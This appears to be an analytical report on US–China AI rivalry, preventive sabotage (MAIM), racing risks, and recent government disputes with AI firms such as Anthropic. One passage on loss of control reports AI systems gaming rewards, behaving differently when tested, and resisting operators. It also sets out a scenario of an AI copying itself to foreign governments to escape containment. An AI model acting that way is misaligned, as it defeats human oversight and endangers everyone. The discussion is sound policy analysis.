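A nuclear war would probably belong in the bottom row, since a country could lose more than it hoped to gain. This fits the historical record fairly well. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, when neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, even though China had no bomb yet.

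However, a state that would never choose certain nuclear war might still accept some risk of it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. The model also assumes that the rising state concedes everything it can in the present period, which real governments rarely do. If it offered only 60 percent, at a war cost of 0.1, an expected fall of just 0.02 would be enough to cause an attack.

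The rising state has no reason to start a war in this model, because it will be stronger if it waits. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that weak and rising states do sometimes go to war, and give Germany and Japan in the Second World War as examples. A leader in AI might also attack to keep its lead. Karl Mueller mentions this possibility in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others.

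### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of preventive action could keep the peace, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, no state would try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack.

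They argue that a rival would have reason to act whether or not the leader could control its AI. A superintelligence that escaped control could threaten everyone, and one that obeyed the leader could leave the rival as helpless as the Aztecs were against the conquistadors. MAIM is one of three parts of their strategy, along with keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI away from terrorists, and staying competitive so that no other state reaches superintelligence first.

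A state might begin with covert sabotage that degrades a rival's training runs, then escalate to physically damaging its AI infrastructure. Maginative's *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* lists cyberattacks, insiders and the disruption of data centres among the possible methods. Mueller adds attacks on power supplies and chip factories, and the assassination of researchers. Subtle sabotage is less likely to start a war, partly because the victim may not know who did it or even that it happened, but the victim can also repair the damage and continue. A missile strike would do more lasting damage but would be much harder to deny.

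Deterrence requires a visible and convincing threat, because a government will hold back only if it expects its rivals to stop it. But states would be most willing to use methods that work best in secret, and the most convincing methods could start a war between nuclear powers.

### Would the threat work?

Michael Mazarr of RAND raises several further objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, some of which he first made with two colleagues. One is that neither government could observe the other's progress well enough to justify starting a war. Satellites can count missile silos and photograph data centres, but much of what makes an AI system capable is in its code and training data. As Rendall and colleagues explain, even the available AI tests are imprecise, so two governments could look at similar evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

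Another objection is that there is no clear red line for an attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and to arrive in some fields long before others. A state might find that a rival's AI was superhuman at programming but mediocre at planning military operations. It would have to decide whether to attack, and the rival would have to guess its decision. Attacking too early might start a war over an ordinary commercial product, while waiting too long might let the rival's AI become good enough to defeat the attack. Mazarr warns that both sides would watch each other with near paranoia.

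The two governments could in principle agree to limit the source of the power shift, for example by capping the size of training runs, instead of fighting over its results. This would help only if each side could check that the other was complying, and Kreps notes that software is much easier to copy, hide or selectively reveal than missiles are.

An attacker would also face too many targets. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Many American data centres would be useless for advanced AI, but the important ones are spread across a large country. Because so much compute is outside the frontier laboratories, a government could also move work to data centres that survived an attack.

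Even a very successful attack might only delay a leading project, and it would give the victim a strong reason to move its next project underground. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of the compute available to the project, algorithmic progress would eventually let it do as much with the remaining tenth as it could have done before the attack. This would take about two years at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites and about seven months at the fastest. These estimates exclude rebuilding, which would shorten the delay, and damage to research, which would lengthen it.

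Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because enough of each side's weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate, so neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM instead depends on each side being ready to strike first and on each side's AI projects remaining vulnerable.

These objections do more damage to the claim that sabotage would deter states than to the claim that states would try it. Suppose a covert operation has a 10 percent chance of preventing a fall of 0.3 in a state's chance of winning. With w = 5, the attempt is worth 0.1 × 5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so it makes sense if the expected loss from trying, including any retaliation, is below 0.15. An untraceable cyberattack might easily meet that condition. Mueller makes the same general point, that a defender cannot deter an attacker who has very little to lose just by making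 the attack unlikely to succeed. MAIM might therefore produce a great deal of sabotage without stopping the race.

### Are rivals behaving this way?

As far as outsiders can tell, neither the United States nor China behaves as if it were about to lose everything. Mazarr says that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. By most accounts, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as inventing it. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not seem to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They also point out that the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. A government that believed a decisive advantage was close would probably not let its main rival buy chips that could help it catch up.

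Mueller suggests that, rather than attack, China might be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and expecting to put it to better use. China would then want to steal American research, so sabotaging it would be counterproductive. This strategy is appealing if Ding is right that the widest adopter gains most, but very risky if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months could be decisive.

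Who controls American AI may also affect how rivals respond. Mueller says that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could effectively control and use an AGI that belonged to a private laboratory. If so, leaving AI in private hands might make the United States look less threatening. But Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite evidence against this. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Private ownership may therefore have done little to calm rivals' fears, and a government takeover might confirm them.

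### The dangers of racing

If rivals neither attack nor give up, they will probably speed up their own AI projects. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose such a race, that the race could lead to war, and that humans could lose control of AI.

The United States could lose an AI race, since at most one competitor can win. It might also create the opponent it means to beat. If China is not yet racing, an American sprint and loud claims that the race will decide everything could persuade it to start. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, which has an obvious interest in favourable policies.

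A race could also cause war by increasing the pressure on leaders in a crisis. Military AI would leave them less time to decide, and a weaker state might be tempted to automate part of its nuclear command so that it could still retaliate after a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built such a system, called "dead hand". After a hidden cyberattack, a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems had already failed. Taiwan makes the problem worse, because China and the United States might go to war over it anyway, and a race would make its chip factories even more valuable to both.

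Loss of human control differs from the dangers of earlier arms races because no state would win. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they want, but the system may learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training. Rendall and colleagues give examples of systems that knowingly broke rules to get a reward. Some systems can also tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so good test results may not show what a system will do later. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal might resist its operators even if it was not hostile to them.

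An AI might also exploit the rivalry between states. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that an AI could send copies of itself to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that was falling behind would have a strong reason to accept. The balance of power would then make the AI harder to contain, since any country that refused its help would fear that another had accepted.

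Racing increases these risks because safety work takes time, and the least cautious competitor may finish first. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a chance of 10 percent or more of losing control rather than fall behind. If three projects each took an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 27 percent. Even the most careful government could suffer from another's mistake.

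It is very uncertain how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such an AI would not have to be superintelligent, and the figure does not measure how often it would succeed. Fearon is more sceptical and asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

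Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the same risk, arguing that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety, whereas each of two evenly matched competitors would risk falling behind if it slowed down. This is a good argument if the leader can get far enough ahead without provoking an attack, and would then choose to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt both conditions, and say that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

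They would rather begin with safety research and share the results with everyone, including China. The United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Such sharing requires little trust, because no government benefits if a rival loses control of its AI.

### When rivals have a reason to cooperate

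*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In this version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose each country gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Sabotage is the better choice whatever the other country does (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so both sabotage and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

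Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of striking first, and each addition makes the competition worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because it often helps people cooperate by letting them punish cheating in the next round. It may help less here because a breakthrough could leave the loser unable to punish anyone.

Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI. In the example above, suppose that each country that chooses sabotage also creates a risk that lowers both countries' payoffs by r. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then yields 4 − r, compared with 3 for cooperating. Sabotaging a hostile rival yields 1 − 2r, compared with −r for cooperating. If r is greater than 1, cooperating is better in both cases,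 so both governments would cooperate even without a treaty or goodwill.

They would have to believe in the danger, though. In an earlier RAND model, the decision to speed up AGI development likewise depends on how governments perceive the risks and the benefits of being first. A government that dismissed loss of control as science fiction would act as if r were zero. According to Rendall and colleagues, the same disbelief could also make preventive war less likely, since a government that did not take superintelligence seriously would not fight to stop it.

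### Could a leader reassure its rivals?

Patell and Guest look for ways to solve the commitment problem itself. They propose that the United States demonstrate *restraint*, meaning it would choose not to threaten another country's survival even if AI made this easy. They call the outcome rivals fear "trampling".

A leading state's promise not to dominate others would not be very convincing by itself. Governments usually try to make promises credible by "tying their hands", for example by making them in public so that breaking them would be embarrassing. But the gains from dominating the world could far outweigh any embarrassment, so an aggressive government would make the promise and break it later. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to punish the United States. Leaders also change, and even a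 sincere leader might be corrupted by so much power.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, actions that would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. Some of these would change war powers or the written specifications for how AI models should behave. Others rely on speculative technologies that might one day defend other countries or automatically weaken American systems. Safeguards that the American government could quietly remove would not solve the problem, because its rivals would expect it to remove them.

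Hendrycks and a colleague say in a reply to critics of MAIM that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest agree that full reassurance would probably be impossible if a rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. But in practice a rival would be unsure whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States would get it, and what the United States would do with it. To prevent an attack, restraint only has to make the danger seem less bad than war. In the second row of the earlier table, where war is a loss of 1, reducing a rival's estimated chance of total defeat from 60 to 40 percent would be enough.

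Restraint would be in the leader's own interest, since it would avoid a very expensive war. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. But restraint also requires a government that can make commitments on behalf of its AI developers. If a firm held the most capable system, a presidential promise would reassure China only if the president could make the firm obey.

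### Preparing for an attack

The United States could instead make an attack less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

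Mazarr proposes a similar mixture called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States improved its intelligence gathering, kept investing in AI, and protected its infrastructure by dispersing, hiding and hardening it. In the two-period model, resilience lowers p for a rival considering an attack, and defences against new weapons lower D for a state that fears falling behind.

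These proposals are more robust than MAIM because they do not require anyone to identify the moment when an attack is justified. But they can create a security dilemma. Hidden and hardened data centres would protect the United States, but they would also make its progress harder to observe and would remove China's last means of stopping it. If China expected the protection to be finished in two years, it might act within the next year. The danger would be smaller if both countries became resilient at about the same time.

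### Would faster progress be safer?

Unlike most of these writers, who treat speed as a danger, Kreps argues that faster and more open progress would shorten the riskiest period, the long stretch before AGI when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

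She also thinks that AGI could help prevent wars. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would affect a rival, and how the rival might respond. If several countries used compatible systems, they might make similar forecasts and be less likely to misread one another. In her view, they would only need to see test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress. She does not expect them to share one AGI or reveal all their secrets.

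Kreps and Mazarr both want governments to know more about each other's AI. But Mazarr finds gradual progress reassuring because no single step gives anyone a decisive advantage, while Kreps worries that it gives governments more years in which to make a mistake. Brundage responds to the case for speed by arguing that competition is already causing companies to neglect safety, and expects the consequences to become more serious as AI improves.

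Her argument works for wars that begin with a misunderstanding, but not for those caused by the commitment problem, which can occur even when both sides understand the situation perfectly. In the two-period model, the declining state attacks because it knows p, c, w and D. Better information could prevent a war if it showed that a rival was weaker than it seemed, but it could cause one if it showed that the rival would soon be far ahead. Faster progress would probably also increase D, unless several countries advanced together.

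Transparency is also hardest to get from the government with the most to hide. Kreps acknowledges that a state could be at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress and its rivals do not, and suggests that China might keep its work secret to gain an edge. She therefore proposes small, verifiable steps, such as tracking compute and data centres' energy use. These measures would show roughly how much AI a country could train, but not what the systems could do or how its leaders planned to use them.

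## What happened when governments and AI firms disagreed

A president's promise of restraint would reassure China only if the president could make American AI firms obey. In several recent disputes, governments that tried to stop a firm from doing something mostly succeeded, at least for a while. There is much less evidence that governments can make a firm build what they want.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

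American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither side disputes these facts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

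Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Pentagon said it did not want to do either. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, calling mass surveillance of Americans illegal and denying any interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. In public, the two sides mostly disagreed about who should set the limits. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

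The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to do that in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Its limits were only written terms, and the government no longer disputes this.

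On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. A judge later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

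Anthropic refused, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed in early March under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

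Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's ban in late March and ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. The law at issue in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but not that it could order a boycott.

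Anthropic lost in Washington, where a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. The majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

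The two courts also interpreted some of the evidence differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one government agency. The California order describes what seems to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dissenting appeals judge thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

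Lawyers disagree about which court had the better argument. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that under the majority's reasoning, a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection might also count as a supply chain risk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

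The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He notes that the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force.

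So far Anthropic has kept its two restrictions and lost the Pentagon's business. The contract was small for Anthropic. It was worth at most $200 million, about a quarter of one percent of the $81.3 billion that Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports the company raised when it listed on the stock market in November. The boycott was far more dangerous because it could have forced cloud providers and other large companies to choose between Anthropic and the military, but Judge Lin blocked it. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has still cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

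The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic partly because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. But the government had trouble giving up Claude. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, says the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

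Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", and that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much broader limits than the two restrictions described in the California order. The order only covers events up to August, and the terms may have changed since then. Michael may also have described them loosely.

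### Eighteen days of export controls

The Commerce Department's dispute with Anthropic over the letter about Claude Fable 5 was much shorter. From 12 June 2026, the letter cut off access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The two products share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use. According to the National Law Review, officials worried about a way to bypass these safeguards and find weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence.

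Anthropic took Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality, but older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns and working with the company, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

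The order was legally doubtful, but it still took the models away from every customer at once. It ended after 18 days. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic needed about a month to get even a temporary court order against the ban, and six months to get Judge Lin's full ruling. A temporary ban can therefore give a government much of what it wants even if a court would eventually reject it. A few weeks can matter in this industry; Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos less than six weeks after Hegseth's deadline.

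In February the Pentagon objected that Anthropic placed too many limits on Claude, and in June the Commerce Department objected that users could evade the limits too easily. Each department may have been right about its own problem, since a limit can get in a soldier's way and still fail to stop a hacker. But a firm cannot satisfy a government whose departments want different things, and those departments would have to agree on their aims before the government could direct AI research.

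Because the ban included Anthropic's own staff, a longer one could have slowed the company's research as well as its sales, since a firm cannot easily improve a model that many of its researchers are barred from using. It would not have determined what the remaining researchers worked on.

### A voluntary accord

Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls on their most capable models, outside audits and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), but it is voluntary. An executive order he signed the same day imposes no duties on private companies either, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order mainly requires federal agencies to say "super intelligence"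 instead of "artificial intelligence".

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will also consult AI companies, consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure.

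By early December the accord had a timetable. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House said each company would hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the year. The companies committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

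Nobody can yet say whether these audits will change anything. A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and the White House has announced no penalty for missing a deadline. The accord might still matter indirectly. Arnold & Porter thinks voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, which might one day affect a lawsuit. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to make the framework binding, so a firm that broke its promises could help bring about stricter rules.

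The accord also complicates the usual picture of governments restraining reckless firms. Several leaders of AI companies have recently warned that development is moving too fast, while Trump says nobody can slow it down. If he means it, the companies may be agreeing to controls that the government would not otherwise have demanded. It will remain unclear whether the accord restrains anyone unless an auditor advises against a release that the company still wants to make.

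### Stopping a listing and choosing chips in China

The halted stock market listing of Ant Group is a useful Chinese comparison, though it did not involve AI. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators less than two weeks before they stopped the listing, which would have been the largest share sale in history. Ant then had to reorganise its business under closer supervision. Ma gave up control of the company in January 2023, and regulators fined it about $1 billion that July.

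Ma and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both publicly criticised their governments before those governments acted against their companies. Anthropic could sue, and one judge found that the US government had broken the law. Ant did not publicly challenge its regulators. What happened to Ant shows that Beijing could stop a very powerful firm and change who controlled it. It does not prove that the regulators were punishing Ma for his speech, since they had ordinary reasons to act, as Ant arranged enormous amounts of lending while putting up little of its own money.

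DeepSeek provides a more direct test of whether Beijing can steer AI research. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. DeepSeek apparently tried to do what officials wanted, but the chips were not good enough. The report doesn't establish how strongly officials pressed the company or what would have happened if it had refused.

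### What Europe can do to foreign developers

The European Union (EU) has few leading AI firms but a large market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

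Developers can choose whether to sign the code of practice that the European Commission endorsed as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still obey the Act if they want to sell their models in Europe.

A firm's last resort is to leave the EU. If a firm keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit and earns 15 percent of its revenue in Europe, leaving would cost it 3 percent of its total revenue each year, the same as paying the maximum fine every year. Leaving would cost more than the fines only if Europe's share of its revenue were larger. This comparison understates the Commission's influence, because most firms would never face such fines and complying may be much cheaper. Still, the threat to leave is credible. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its new models that could handle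 images from the EU, complaining that the regulations were unpredictable.

The European Commission can remove an AI model from the European market, but it has no comparable power to keep one there. In June, European customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when Anthropic disabled them because of an American order, and no European law could restore that access. This is one reason foreign customers have looked for AI that the US government cannot switch off.

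### The cases compared

| Case | What the government wanted | Lever | What the firm could refuse | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Claude for all lawful uses | Exclusion from military contracts | The new contract terms | Anthropic keeps its two restrictions but has lost Pentagon work; its appeal continues |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No access for foreign nationals | Export control order | Little, unless a court intervened | Controls ended after 18 days |
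| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board review | A public promise | All of it | First deadlines fall on 31 December |
| Ant Group | A less risky business under closer supervision | Halting its share sale | Almost nothing | The founder gave up control in 2023 |
| European Commission | Compliance with the AI Act | Fines and removal from the market | The voluntary code, or the European market | Powers in force since August |

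Governments got results fastest when they used their control over something the firm could not replace, such as permission to serve foreigners or to sell shares. Anthropic could more easily replace its Pentagon contract. Hegseth seems to have understood this, since his attempted boycott would have threatened much more of Anthropic's business than losing the contract did.

### Why stopping is easier than directing

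To stop a model, officials need an order that someone is willing to enforce, but they do not need to know how the model works or what its developers should do next. An order to carry out research is harder to enforce because only the researchers may know whether they are making a serious effort. A government could tell a firm to give 30 percent of its computing power to a military project and check this from the data centre's records. It would be much harder to check whether the firm had assigned its best people, or whether they had kept their best ideas for something else.

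None of the American disputes properly tested whether a government can direct AI research. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not, and the Pentagon wanted different contract terms for a model that Anthropic had already built. The American record therefore offers little evidence either way. Governments have long directed weapons research by paying willing companies to do it, and OpenAI's deal suggests that some AI firms are willing.

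The power to stop can also influence research indirectly. The appeals court accepted that the way a firm trains its model can make the firm a supply chain risk. A developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to train models that refuse fewer military requests, even if nobody orders it to. This pressure should be strongest on firms that depend most on government customers. Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite the pressure.

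How much power a state loses relative to others by excluding an AI firm depends on how good the alternatives are. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are only a few months apart, as Cotra estimates, the Pentagon loses at most a few months of progress by doing without one of them. If one firm pulled two years ahead, excluding it would leave the American military with much weaker AI than that firm could provide. The government would then have a stronger reason to compel the firm, and the firm would have more power to resist. No dispute so far has involved a firm with such a lead.

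### How much a few cases can prove

The table includes three clear attempts by governments to stop a firm from doing something, and all three succeeded at least for a time. Three cases are weak evidence of a general rule. Even if they were independent and typical, interventions that worked only 37 percent of the time would still succeed three times in a row about one time in twenty.

Two of these cases involved Anthropic and the same American administration within four months, so they are not independent, and the Chinese case predates modern chatbots. The cases may also be atypical, because a firm that expects to lose will often give in before anyone hears about it, and a government that expects to lose may never make the demand. Most public disputes are ones in which both sides thought they could win or cared too much to back down. The public record understates governments' power if firms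 often concede quietly, and overstates it if officials often drop demands that would fail.

The evidence also comes from AI that rival firms could roughly match and that ran in data centres where governments could still enforce the law. Cotra worries about a firm whose AI is vastly better than anyone else's, and Barnett worries about dangerous models that run on only a few chips. A government that could stop Anthropic from serving foreigners in June 2026 might be unable to stop such a firm or the use of such models.

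## What governments want from advanced AI

The disputes between governments and AI firms show what governments can prevent, but give little evidence of what they would do with advanced AI if they controlled it, which depends on their aims. A government might want dominance, meaning enough power to overrule other states, or it might mainly want wealth, independence from foreign suppliers, or safety. Safety can mean protection from rivals or from accidents with AI, and a policy that improves one can weaken the other.

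Suppose a government can sell chips to a rival. Selling them would raise its own AI output by 10 units, because the profits would pay for research, and the rival's by 12. Keeping them would raise its own output by 4 and leave the rival's unchanged. A government that wants wealth would sell the chips, while one that wants dominance would keep them. A rival that wants independence might refuse to buy them even at a good price.

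Published strategies state a government's aims, but officials write them for an audience. Spending is harder to fake, though most American AI spending is private. A government's conduct is usually the best evidence of what it wants because it often involves giving something up, but conduct also reflects what the government believes.

### The United States: a lead that also pays

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, describes a race for global dominance in AI, but its goal is much milder than Bostrom's world domination. It argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits, so it calls for American companies to export complete packages of chips, models and applications to allies and partners. A state that hoped to rule the world with a secret superintelligence would have little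 reason to sell so much of its technology abroad.

In September 2026 Trump put the aim more bluntly: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote this along with his claim that the United States leads China and will continue to. When he met Xi Jinping that month, Trump agreed to an alert system for AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not define winning in any of these statements.

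Decisions about chip exports are better evidence, because the government has to choose between money and a wider lead. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then allowed the sales that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has suggested Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

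The U.S. administration seems to want a lead over China that American companies can still profit from. It would probably sell China neither chip if it cared only about dominance, and it would sell the Blackwell now if it cared only about money. The November rule on rented computing power fits this reading. It restricts shipments to countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil but, according to Head Topics, exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

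Some of the policy may reflect disputes within the administration and timing more than a settled aim. Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. When reporters asked Trump about these divisions just before he flew to China, he said it was a bad time to insult the Chinese. Moravcsik would expect such domestic disputes.

Other officials describe the American aim as security. Bessent says that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers already use. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said in December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China or change its regime. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that he also insisted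 on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. Colby was talking about the region as a whole rather than AI, but his position, applied to AI, would still require the United States to stay ahead. Chinese leaders might find it hard to tell a permanent American lead from an attempt at dominance.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The administration has not created one. Federal spending on non-defence AI research is tiny compared with private investment, which suggests that the government expects any US lead in AI to come mostly from private firms.

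### Where the idea of a race came from

Seeing AI as a race can make dominance seem like the natural aim, so it matters who popularized that view. Rendall and colleagues cite *When the chips are down* (2026), in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors treat technology actors as "power brokers" in the supposed race between the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives some of the history.

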